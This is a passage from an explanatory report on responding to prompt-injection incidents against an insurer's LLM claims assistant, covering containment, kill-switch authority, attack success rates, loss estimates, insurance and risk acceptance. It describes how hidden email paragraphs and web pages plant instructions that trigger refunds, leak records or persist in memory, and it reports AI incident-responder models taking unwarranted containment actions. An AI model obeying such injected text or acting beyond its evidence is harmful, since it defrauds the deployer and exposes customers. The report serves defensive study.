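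Finally, employees take over the claims. If the inbox receives 200 emails a day and each takes ten minutes, the work takes about 33 hours a day and needs four or five people, who would have to work an unplanned weekend. A handler who corrects a policy record may also destroy evidence by overwriting the version the model read, so the investigator should copy the affected records before the handlers begin.

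### Memory that outlasts a password change

The memory step is easy to forget because responses to hijacked accounts don't usually include one. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes three flaws in the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot. One let a web page plant an instruction in Copilot's permanent memory when a user asked for a summary of the page. The summary looked normal, and the instruction then applied in all the user's later conversations. In one demonstration, a planted instruction made Copilot describe a security vulnerability as posing no risk.

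After an account hijacking, responders typically change the password, end all open sessions and re-enrol the device. These steps shut out someone logged in as the user, but none of them removed the planted instruction. The attacker didn't need to log in, because Copilot was reading the instruction from the user's saved memory. Responders could have completed every step and closed the incident with the assistant still under the attacker's influence. According to the United Nations University, the only reliable remedy was for the user to review and reset the memory by hand. Varonis adds that the attacker's change to the memory left no log entry that security tools would flag.

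Microsoft rated the Copilot flaws 8.8 out of 10 for severity and repaired them on its own servers in August 2026, eight months after Varonis reported them, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws in a real attack. A fix that stops new instructions from entering memory doesn't necessarily delete old ones, so users of any product with a memory should still check what it has stored.

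### Different systems, different first moves

CoSAI's containment advice depends on how an organisation has built its system. The right-hand column applies the advice to the insurer.

| Type of system | CoSAI's short-term advice | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Validate inputs, filter content, lower the temperature | Screen emails and draft replies |
| Model with memory | Reset memory, isolate sessions, purge conversation history | Clear the notes on customers |
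| Model that retrieves documents | Quarantine the data source, check what the search returns | Stop consulting the luggage repairer's price list |
| Agent | Disable tools, tighten authorisation, check for excess privileges | Withdraw the refund tool |
| Agent that retrieves documents | Combine these measures | Several of the above at once |

The claims assistant belongs in the last row because it looks up policy records before it acts. The insurer should still start with the tools, since that measure works even before anyone knows where the instruction came from.

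The advice to lower the temperature is doubtful for prompt injection. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and lowering it makes the model favour its most likely output more strongly. This helps if a refund request is an unlikely response to the hidden paragraph, but it makes the attack more reliable if the request is already the most likely response.

### Who may switch it off

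In CoSAI's sample table of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an AI engineer is responsible for doing it. The commander consults legal and compliance staff and informs the communications team. Separating the decision from the work makes sense because they require different knowledge. The commander weighs the possible losses against the disruption, while the engineer knows which permission to remove and what else will stop working. An engineer who had to decide alone might hesitate to halt a service that the claims department relies on.

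The table doesn't include the head of claims, who normally decides whether the assistant runs but may be unreachable on a Saturday night. By the time a lawyer calls back, the assistant may have paid the day's remaining refunds. The head of claims can avoid this by giving the duty officer written authority, in advance, to withdraw any tool or stop the whole assistant without asking anyone. An unnecessary shutdown delays refunds by a few hours, whereas a late one could cost £10,000 and expose a customer's address. Restarting the assistant is rarely urgent, so the head of claims can keep that decision. CoSAI likewise advises getting leadership's approval at key stages of recovery.

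The duty officer also needs a reliable way to cut off the assistant. Japan's AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface that has higher privileges than the AI system and keeps working when the system behaves abnormally. The insurer could add a setting to its payment software that rejects every request from the assistant's account. The officer could use it without waking an engineer, and it would work even if an attacker had taken over the assistant's application.

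### Why poor observation leads to a wider shutdown

The AI Safety Institute uses two axes, observability and controllability, to assess an organisation's ability to respond, which gives four combinations. Observability is how far people can monitor, in real time, the basis of an AI system's decisions, its internal state and the data passing through it. Controllability is how far they can limit the effects of the system's behaviour as the situation requires.

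| | Staff can control the system | Staff cannot control the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff can observe the system** | The ideal: they find the faulty part and stop only that | Limited control: they see the problem but can't intervene |
| **Staff cannot observe the system** | Limited observation: they can stop things but don't know which, so they stop too much | Unmanaged: the most dangerous combination |

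Suppose the assistant starts sending honest customers' refunds to an unfamiliar account. If the log records which documents went into each prompt, an investigator may find that every affected claim used the repairer's price list and no unaffected claim did. An engineer can then remove the price list while the assistant keeps processing other claims. Without that record, responders can't rule out the emails, the price list, the policy records or a change in the model as the cause, so they have to shut down the whole assistant.

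One of the institute's invented scenarios follows the same pattern. An attacker hides an instruction in a company's list of frequently asked questions, and its call-centre AI begins telling customers "Returns are free." Return requests overwhelm the warehouse. Investigators find no trace of the instruction, so the company stops using AI for a time. In the institute's ideal version, monitoring detects the altered entry at once and the AI switches to a backup list. That version assumes the monitoring can distinguish a malicious edit from an ordinary one, which is difficult. A dated record of every change to the list would be much simpler and could still prevent some of the disruption.

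The institute's proposed system includes an AI that infers the cause of an incident and picks the smallest containment that will work. *OpenSec* (2026) tested AI models as incident responders on 40 simulated incidents each. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every incident, but took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious, acting in 62.5% of incidents and taking a wrong action in 45%. When the models acted, they had correctly identified the real threat, but they also blocked harmless things. They took more than half of their actions without first fetching trusted evidence about the target. Newer models have since replaced these and may show more restraint, which an insurer could measure in its own simulations before giving a model the power to shut anything down.

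### Why there is seldom a patch

When a model follows a fake memo, engineers have no faulty line of code to correct. Microsoft describes the root cause of an AI incident as a probability distribution shaped by training data, context and users' inputs. Further training can make the model less likely to follow such memos, but it may also change how the model handles other tasks.

Only the provider can retrain its model, adjust the guardrails it runs or bring back a version it has withdrawn. Returning to an older version helps only if a newer one caused the problem, and in the case of the suitcase the model had not changed for weeks. The insurer can send the provider the saved prompt and ask for an improvement, but it shouldn't rely on getting one quickly, given that Microsoft took eight months to fix CoSnitch.

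The rest of the claims assistant is ordinary software, which the insurer can patch. Its engineers could make the refund tool ignore any account number the model supplies and pay only into the account on the customer's file. This would stop an attacker from diverting other people's refunds, but not the stranger with the suitcase, who bought a real policy and could have put their own account on file. To stop that fraud, the engineers would have to move the rule about evidence of damage out of the prompt and into code, so that the payment software rejects a refund if nobody has confirmed the damage.

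### Microsoft's three stages

Lasting repairs take time, so Microsoft divides the work into three stages. In the first hour, responders reduce the active harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, they look for wider patterns and extend the protection to related items, which requires automation because there may be thousands of them. In the last stage, they fix the source of the problem, for example by updating a classifier (a model that sorts acceptable content from unacceptable) or changing the AI model itself. Microsoft sets no deadline for this stage because the earlier ones give responders time to complete it.

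In the first hour, the insurer would withdraw the refund tool and block the exact wording of the fake memo. By Sunday evening, it would have searched its saved prompts for similar paragraphs, contacted the affected customers and checked whether its other agents read the same kind of email. The new refund rules might take another two weeks. Microsoft can complete the third stage for its own products, but a deployer can complete only the part that concerns its own software.

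The insurer should keep the phrase blocked only as a stopgap. Microsoft calls lists of blocked phrases necessary for triage but "a losing proposition as a permanent solution", because attackers adapt. If the insurer blocks "the claims team has checked this case", the next email can say that the claims department signed it off on Thursday, or say the same thing in Welsh. The filter will also block complaints from honest customers, such as "I was told the claims team has checked this case, but I still haven't been paid".

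### How many clean tests are enough

After a repair, CoSAI advises teams to try to reproduce the attack and to run red-team exercises, in which people attack the system with permission. Suppose the insurer's testers send the repaired assistant 300 attacks and none produces a refund. The assistant may still be vulnerable, because a test of that size would often miss an attack that succeeds once in 500 attempts.

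A short calculation shows how high the true success rate could still be. Let *p* be the chance that one attack succeeds, and assume that it is the same in every trial and that the trials are independent. Each attack fails with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

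(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. The equation then becomes *n* × *p* ≈ 3, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an attack fails in all 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 1%. If the true rate were above 1%, a test of this size would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. Even a 1% rate may be too high for an inbox where a stranger can try again as often as they like.

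The 3/*n* rule applies only when no attack succeeds. One success in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If the engineers then change the prompt, they have a different system and must start counting again. If they leave it unchanged and repeat the test until a batch has no successes, they must still count the earlier ones.

The testers should also run genuine past claims through the assistant, because a filter that rejected every email would pass the attack test but also block genuine claims.

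### An attacker who adapts

The calculation assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones. Replaying one email 3,000 times measures only how often that email works. Testing 3,000 different emails is better, but if they all imitate internal memos, the result is weak evidence of how often an email imitating an airline's damage report would work. A real attacker can study each refusal, change the approach and keep using whatever works. The success rate can then rise from one attempt to the next, and the attempts are no longer independent.

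All 720 of the outside firm's attacks on Anthropic's coding agent failed. If they had been independent trials of a single system, the upper bound on the attack success rate would have been about 0.4%. Rehberger's attack, which by his account works 80% of the time, came later the same month. The earlier result could still be accurate for the attacks in that test, but it couldn't limit the success rate of an attack that nobody had tried.

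Testers can reduce this problem by adapting too. The insurer could pay a few skilled people to spend a week attacking the assistant, knowing exactly how the repair works and seeing every refusal. If they failed to break it, that would be stronger evidence than a test on 3,000 fixed emails, although no simple formula turns it into a bound.

Repairs in ordinary code are easier to check. An engineer can disconnect the model and send the refund tool a request with the wrong account number, as if an attack on the model had already succeeded. If the tool takes the account number only from the customer's file, the wording of an email can't change it. The engineer still has to look for other ways around the rule, such as an email that gets the assistant to change the file, but doesn't have to estimate how often attacks on the model succeed.

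Testing the model can't prove that the repair will hold, so the insurer also needs a watch period, a time of closer monitoring after the repair. Microsoft recommends sustained monitoring after each of its three stages because a single test pass doesn't show that a fix will hold under varied conditions. CoSAI advises restoring a service in phases, with criteria for moving to the next phase.

The insurer might have employees approve every refund for the first two weeks. It could then allow ten automatic refunds a day of up to £50, which limits the possible loss to £500 a day. Someone would read the log every evening. The insurer would restore the old limits only after a further month without an unexplained payment. A month without one could simply mean that nobody attacked, so the insurer's testers should send new attacks to the live inbox during this period, using test policies and accounts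 the insurer controls. They should also check any stored memory, since a planted note might take effect only when a particular customer writes again.

### Whether LLMs need a framework of their own

Guidance on AI incidents differs on how much established practice still applies. Microsoft says most of the fundamentals hold, including clear command, early containment and a culture in which staff can raise an alarm without fear of blame. It also wants organisations to add new categories of harm, new kinds of monitoring and staged repairs. The AI Safety Institute sees larger gaps in the existing frameworks, particularly in observing and controlling systems whose behaviour changes, but it presents its proposal as an extension that "does not replace" them.

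The case for a separate framework is that ordinary procedures can mislead responders. The CoSnitch researchers found an attack that survives the standard steps for a hijacked account. A responder trained to replay an input once and look for a bug might also close an incident too early. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that one incident can combine natural-language input, model behaviour, retrieved documents and tools. It calls for standard incident categories, evidence formats and post-incident evaluation methods, none of which a general incident response plan provides.

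However, AI incident response frameworks keep much of the old structure. *AIR* (2026), which presents itself as the first such framework for LLM agents, builds checks into the agent's operation and then moves through containment, recovery and eradication. CoSAI's procedure also follows NIST's phases. The main difference is what responders do at each stage, such as copying a memory before deleting it or testing a repair hundreds of times.

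Tuscano and Disso (2026), writing in the *Journal of Cybersecurity and Privacy*, argue that generative AI has created types of incident that traditional frameworks were not designed to manage. They propose a framework based on six recurring types, with a playbook that follows NIST's current guide and adds material from AI security sources. They tested it with simulated scenarios and reviews by practitioners in universities, finance and technology. Agreement between raters was high, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The framework scored 86.4 out of 100 for usability, and incidents took less time to resolve than under baseline procedures.

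These results support adapting general procedures for AI, but they don't show that an organisation should replace its existing plan, because the framework is itself adapted from NIST's. Faster resolution is also an incomplete measure of success. A team could resolve the suitcase incident quickly by shutting down the whole assistant, or by closing the case with a false note still in the assistant's memory.

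Experts see a need for better guidance. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists, who ranked frameworks and playbooks for AI incidents third among the most cost-effective priorities. The ranking is based on their judgement, not on tests of either approach.

Extending the existing plan is the better choice for the insurer. Its staff already know the plan, and an attack may begin with a compromised laptop and reach the AI later, as at Binance. With two plans, the duty officer would have to decide which one applied before knowing what had happened. The extended plan still needs specific instructions for the AI, because a junior employee told to "contain the affected system" wouldn't know from that which permission to remove.

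A better test of the two approaches would give similar teams the same simulated attack and compare how much money they lost, how many honest claims they interrupted and whether they found the planted memory. The insurer can start with the simpler drills that CoSAI recommends, in which staff practise containment and measure their response times. For example, a tester could send the assistant a harmless injection on a Saturday evening and time how long the duty officer takes to stop the refunds.

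## Estimating how much risk remains

A drill shows how quickly the insurer can stop the refunds. The head of claims also has to judge whether the assistant saves enough money to justify the losses that will still get through. That requires estimating how often attacks will succeed and how much each successful attack will cost. The insurer can work out much of the cost from its own refund limits, but it depends mostly on other people's tests to estimate the likelihood, and those tests are easy to misread.

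### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate is the share of test attacks that make a system do what the attacker wants. It applies to one system facing one kind of attacker, so the insurer can learn almost nothing from a bare statement that "2% of attacks succeed".

How much risk remains can depend more on the attacker's skill than on anything else. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic reports tests that used Shade, an automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan. (A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a new model.) One version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts to hijack a coding agent running Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. That version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against the same model in the same 40 scenarios.

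The task and the number of attempts also change the result. According to VentureBeat, the older Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time. Switching on safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

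Published rates can also differ in whether they count attempts or scenarios. Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.68% of attempts, but at least one attempt worked in 27 of the 40 scenarios. The insurer runs one assistant and loses money if any attempt works, so the scenario count is closer to what it needs.

Finally, the attacker in the test should resemble the one the insurer faces. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* distinguishes between an attacker who plants text and waits for a model to read it and one who can send many queries and learn from the answers. The stranger with the suitcase can do both, because the assistant replies to every email. A test in which the attacker never sees a reply would make the assistant look safer than it is.

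### What recent models score

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, which it created with model developers and government AI institutes in the UK and US. It contains 1,804 attacks that people submitted in public contests, chosen because they worked on several models. Its 37 scenarios include leaks of private data and unintended payments. The table gives Anthropic's reported figures for the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts.

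| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, had a rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. In tool-use scenarios, which are closest to the claims assistant's work, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0%.

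These are very good results, but they cover only the attacks tested, and that set changes. When Anthropic released Opus 5, its rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The later figure for the same model is 4.8%, but most of the rise is probably due to the nine scenarios and 670 attacks Anthropic had since added to its reporting.

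Shade's results are worse. Its stronger version succeeded in 56.87% of attempts on coding agents running Fable 5.1. Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them, cut this to 12.80%. However, every success came after another safety filter had rerouted the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The filter screens for hacking and dangerous biology, so an email about a suitcase would seldom trigger it. But a customer who pays for one model can receive an answer from another, so a test has to cover both.

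Anthropic also tested agents that use a web browser, with ten attempts in each of 110 environments. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time without safeguards. None succeeded in "auto mode", which combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. By the 3/*n* rule, no successes in 110 environments is still consistent with a true rate of nearly 3% of environments. The test was also limited because Anthropic had developed the attacks against a different model, Claude Opus 4.7. An insurer that builds its own assistant on Fable 5.1 shouldn't assume that it gets either safeguard, so the figures without safeguards may be the relevant ones.

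Claude Opus 5.5 followed later in September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. But it is more likely than earlier models to obey malicious instructions in text that a user pastes into a prompt. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) found no figure for the size of this weakness. It could affect the claims assistant, depending on how the application passes emails to the model. An email delivered as the result of a tool call comes with a sign that the text came from elsewhere, while an email placed in the user's message looks much like pasted text.

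Other developers' figures are hard to compare with these. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI also reported robustness, where a higher score is better. PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* as the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in that result, but it suggests that a score of zero may mean only that a test was too easy.

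### Defences against an attacker who adapts

The strongest evidence against relying on fixed tests comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Milad Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities published in October 2025. They examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own safety rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

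Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each defence. In their automated attacks, a program tried candidate texts on the defended model, scored how close each came to the goal, then varied the best ones and tried again. The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, and the contestants broke every defence they faced.

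The developers' reported results may have been accurate, but they came from attacks written before the defence existed, whereas a criminal writes the attack afterwards. The study's result applies only to the kinds of defence it tested, which used special prompts, extra training, or filters and detectors. It gives no reason to doubt the insurer's refund limits, which don't depend on wording.

Model developers have since moved towards adaptive tests. Anthropic cites the study when it warns that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security". OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models scored too well on the common robustness tests for those tests to reveal much more. OpenAI therefore trained a model to attack its other models.

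Even Shade adapts only partly. Gray Swan trains it on earlier Claude models and runs it unchanged on the newest ones, so an attacker who practised on the current model might do better. Anthropic argues that the test otherwise favours the attacker, since real criminals rarely know the system they are attacking and risk being detected on each attempt. Both points are fair, so the test could understate or overstate the real risk.

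### The chance that one of many attempts succeeds

A small chance per email can become a large one when a stranger can keep writing. Let *p* again be the chance that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose an attacker sends the claims assistant 200 differently worded emails, each with a 0.5% chance of working. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of finding a wording that works.

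To turn this into money, the insurer needs to assume what happens next. Suppose the successful wording keeps working and the attacker uses it to take the whole refund allowance of £10,000 a day. The insurer takes two days to notice, and there are four such campaigns a year. The expected loss, which is the average over many years, is

0.633 × £10,000 × 2 × 4 ≈ £51,000 a year

All these inputs are assumptions. The 0.5% rate is higher than Fable 5.1's result on the Gray Swan benchmark and lower than most of Shade's results on coding agents, but nobody has measured the rate for this assistant. The calculation is more useful for showing how the loss changes with each input than for predicting the loss itself.

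| Change to the assumptions | Chance that a campaign succeeds | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | £51,000 |
| *p* is 5% | Almost 100% | £80,000 |
| *p* is 0.05% | 9.5% | £7,600 |
| Daily cap is £5,000 | 63% | £25,000 |
| Insurer notices in one day | 63% | £25,000 |
| *p* is 0.05% and the cap is £5,000 | 9.5% | £3,800 |
| Eight campaigns a year | 63% | £101,000 |

Halving the cap or the time to notice halves the loss whatever *p* is. The benefit of a better model depends on how low *p* gets. Cutting *p* tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, reduces the loss by only about a third, because 200 attempts are still more likely than not to include a success. The next tenfold cut reduces the remaining loss by 85%. Lowering *p* reduces the loss nearly in proportion only when *p* is well below one in the number of attempts, which here means well below 0.5%.

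The average annual loss can also mislead someone who expects to see it in the accounts. When *p* is 0.05%, the average is £7,600, but the insurer loses nothing in about two years out of three and at least £20,000 in each of the others. Three years without a loss would be weak evidence that the assistant was safe.

### Adding the policy records

The calculation so far leaves out leaks of policy records, which the refund limits don't restrict. The loss from a leak depends on how many records the assistant will open and send before someone notices.

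Suppose a successful attacker obtains 1,000 records over the same two days, and each record costs the insurer £50 in letters, complaints and staff time. Each successful campaign would then cost £50,000, or about £127,000 a year on the original assumptions, which is two and a half times the loss from refunds. The figure of 1,000 is an unsupported guess, and the assistant's permissions would allow an attacker to obtain ten times as many records.

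The £50 per record is also a poor measure of harm, because it covers only what the insurer pays. A leaked address that put a customer in danger would still count as £50. Raising the figure wouldn't fix this, since someone other than the insurer bears the harm. The head of claims should consider that harm separately from the total.

### How the estimate can go wrong

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but published results show that they aren't. The table compares some of these results with the values expected if attempts were independent. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

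| Model and test | Success on one attempt | Attempts allowed | Reported success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |

The formula's estimate is roughly right for ten or fifteen attempts but much too high for a hundred or more, probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard, and a single average hides the difference. In Anthropic's browser test, the 29 successful attempts on Fable 5.1 without safeguards all fell in 10 of the 110 environments. If the successes had been spread at random, about 26 environments would have had at least one.

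If half of all claims assistants had a *p* of 1% and the other half couldn't be tricked at all, the average would still be 0.5%. But at least one of 200 attempts would succeed against 87% of the first group and none of the second, or 43% overall instead of the insurer's 63%. The lower figure shouldn't reassure the insurer, because its one assistant belongs to one group or the other, and only a test of that assistant can suggest which.

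Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who adapts does better on later attempts. David C of the NCSC thinks this gives defenders an opportunity, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack, and failed tool calls can reveal the early attempts. If the insurer investigated every refund request that the payment software rejected, it might stop a campaign before it succeeded.

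The annual figure also depends heavily on an easily overlooked assumption, that a successful wording always keeps working. If each email instead had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 emails would produce one refund on average. The loss would then be £200 a campaign, or £800 a year instead of £51,000. Rehberger's reported 80% success rate against Claude Code suggests that a good attack can be reliable, so £51,000 is the more prudent figure.

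The value of *p* changes too, often without any action by the insurer. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the rate in one version of the browser test without safeguards fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. New models don't always improve on old ones, as the pasted-text problem in Opus 5.5 shows. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with a newer model in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and anyone who moves to the newer model needs new figures.

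The number of campaigns is the least certain input. Criminals have begun to put hidden instructions in phishing emails, but nobody has published a rate that would support the estimate of four a year. The true number might be zero or forty, and forty would raise the expected loss from refunds to about £506,000. Campaigns may also arrive together. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows it. A criminal could perfect the wording on another company's assistant and then need only one attempt at the insurer's.

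### Planning from the worst outcome

Because these inputs are so uncertain, the insurer could ignore probability and plan for the worst outcome. This follows from David C's rule that designers should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker use of the assistant's tools, so he wants them to concentrate on safeguards that contain no language model.

For refunds, the worst case is £10,000 for each day that nobody notices. Over a bank holiday weekend, from Friday evening to Tuesday morning, that could reach £40,000. The figure doesn't depend on the model, the attacker's skill or technique, or how often attacks occur. It does assume that the payment software enforces its limits and that someone reads the log on Tuesday. The insurer can check both assumptions directly, which it can't do with *p*.

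Worst-case planning also has a weakness, because it treats a likely loss the same as a very unlikely one. Two assistants with the same permissions look equally dangerous even if one resists a thousand times as many attacks. Used alone, the method would also make human claims handlers look dangerous, since they can be deceived and may have authority to pay much larger sums. David C doesn't rely on it alone, as he also recommends measures that make attacks less likely to succeed.

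Expected loss is better for deciding how much to spend. Suppose the insurer could pay a supervisor £12,000 a year to read the refund log at weekends, cutting the time to notice from two days to one. This would reduce the expected loss by about £25,000 a year if *p* is 0.5%, but by only £3,800 if it is 0.05%. The decision therefore depends on the attack success rate, so better testing may be worth paying for. With only a worst-case figure, the head of claims would know that the supervisor halves the possible loss, but not whether the saving justifies the salary.

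The insurer should start with the worst outcome, because it can change permissions immediately and because an outcome it could not survive would be unacceptable at any plausible value of *p*. It can then use expected loss to help choose among the remaining designs, provided it tries a wide range of inputs and doesn't treat £51,000 as a measurement.

The refunds already pass the first stage if the insurer can afford £40,000. The policy records don't, because in the worst case the assistant leaks every record it can open. Better estimates of *p* wouldn't change that, but a rule in ordinary code could. The mail software could send replies only to the email address on the customer's file, and the records system could let the assistant open only the policy registered to that address. A hidden paragraph could then make the assistant send a customer's details only to that customer's own inbox. Customers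 who write from a new address would have to wait for an employee.

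## Who may accept the remaining risk, and when acceptance is valid

By these estimates, the claims assistant could lose £40,000 in refunds over a bank holiday weekend. It could also leak policy records, unless engineers restrict what it can open and send. Someone has to decide whether to run it with these risks. Risk acceptance is an informed decision, by someone with authority, to carry a residual risk instead of reducing, transferring or avoiding it. A signature alone doesn't make acceptance valid, because the signer may not understand the risk or may have no power to refuse it.

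### Acceptance and what resembles it

The insurer could avoid the refund risk by removing the assistant's access to the refund tool, or reduce it by lowering the daily limit. It could also transfer part of the cost to another company by buying insurance. Unless the insurer gives up automatic refunds, some risk will remain, and accepting that risk means deciding to carry it. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, which sets out how US federal agencies approve their computer systems, treats remaining risk as normal.

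Granting a temporary exception to policy is a separate decision from accepting the risk, and often a different person makes it. Suppose the insurer has a rule that an employee must approve every payment to an outside account. The finance director, who owns that rule, suspends it for the assistant for 60 days while engineers write code that restricts payments to accounts on file. The assistant is then not breaking a company rule, but the head of claims still has to decide whether the insurer should carry a possible £40,000 loss during those 60 days. If the finance director renews the exception five times, the assistant will have run for about a year without anyone asking whether the insurer can accept the risk permanently.

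A company has accepted a risk only if someone had the chance to refuse it. A company that never considered the risk has therefore not accepted it, even if it later calls its inaction a business decision. From outside, it looks much the same as a company that did accept the risk, since both run the same assistant with the same limits. After a loss, however, the company that accepted the risk can name who decided, what that person knew and what would have made them refuse.

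### What insurance covers in 2026

The insurer would have to buy cover for the assistant from another company, as any business would. Until recently most business policies didn't mention AI, which left both sides to argue after a loss about whether it was covered. The industry calls this silent cover.

According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office, a US body that drafts standard policy wording, introduced a generative AI exclusion for general liability policies in January 2026. The exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal or advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. A stolen refund is none of these, so the exclusion makes little difference to cover for refund fraud.

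Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes a broader exclusion from the insurer Berkley, for policies that protect directors, professionals and trustees. The exclusion applies to a customer's use of AI and to its own policies and procedures for AI. Such a policy might not pay if an executive were sued for approving the assistant. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told the journal in July that nobody yet knew how widely insurers would use the new exclusions. No leading court case had tested them.

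Cyber insurance is the more obvious source of cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position for 461 of the possible pairings. About 53% of these positions claimed to cover the threat, 28% were silent and 20% excluded it. The study relied mainly on insurers' public statements, including marketing, so the 53% figure is an upper limit on the cover a customer would actually get.

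Standard cyber policies neither explicitly covered nor excluded AI losses. Payment may depend on whether a prompt injection counts as "unauthorized access to a Computer System", since an attacker can inject a prompt without logging in to anything. Some insurers are now adding explicit AI cover to cyber policies. Others cap cover for AI losses at close to a tenth of the policy's limit, according to Kovrr's *Does Cyber Insurance Cover AI Incidents?* (2026), a post from a company that sells risk-measurement software.

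The table applies this to the claims assistant. The exact wording of a policy could change any of these answers.

| Type of policy | Fraudulent refunds | Leaked policy records |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Unlikely to pay, with or without the new exclusion | Might pay some privacy claims, unless the exclusion applies |
| Standard cyber | Depends on whether an injection counts as unauthorised access | The same dispute, but a better chance |
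| Crime | Uncertain if the policy requires that a person was deceived | Unlikely to pay |
| AI liability | Unlikely to pay, because the loss is the insurer's own | May pay claims that customers bring |

How much an insurer pays also depends on the size of the loss. Many policies leave the first part of any loss with the customer. If that part is £25,000, the insurer pays nothing towards a £20,000 loss from two days of refunds. A leak of 10,000 records at £50 each would cost £500,000, but a £1 million policy that capped AI losses at a tenth of its limit would pay only £100,000.

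Even generous insurance transfers only the financial loss. The customer's address has still been leaked, and the regulator still questions the insurer. The claims assistant has all three parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that expressly covered or excluded this combination, and they advise removing one of the three before looking for cover.

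### The official who may say yes

Risk tolerance is the amount of a given risk that an organisation has decided it can bear. In NIST's framework, the head of the agency is responsible for the strategy that sets this tolerance, and the officials who approve individual systems apply it. The insurer's chief executive might decide that no single fraud may cost more than £50,000 before someone notices, and that no email may give an agent access to more than one customer's records. The second limit restricts access instead of setting an acceptable number of leaked addresses, because no number is obviously tolerable.

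The chief executive should set these limits before seeing the estimates. If the head of claims learns that the worst refund loss is estimated at £40,000 and then proposes a limit of £50,000, the limit doesn't constrain anyone.

NIST uses the term "authorising official" for the senior official who approves a system and formally takes responsibility for operating it, or for using it if an outside company provides it. This person normally controls the system's budget or runs the operations it supports. Before deciding, they read the assessments and the plans for fixing known weaknesses, and consult whoever oversees risk across the agency. They can then authorise the system, usually with conditions and an end date, or refuse.

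The authorising official may appoint a representative to do nearly all of this work, including the daily coordination, but the representative can't make the final decision or sign the document that records it. NIST states that accepting the risk "cannot be delegated to other officials within the organization".

NIST does not allow an authorising official to keep the title and have someone else accept the risk. The head of an agency can, however, assign the power to authorise systems to a lower level, and two officials can share it under a written agreement. At the insurer, the chief executive can appoint the head of claims as authorising official, and the claims operations manager can prepare everything for the decision. If the head of claims is away, the decision should wait or go to the chief executive.

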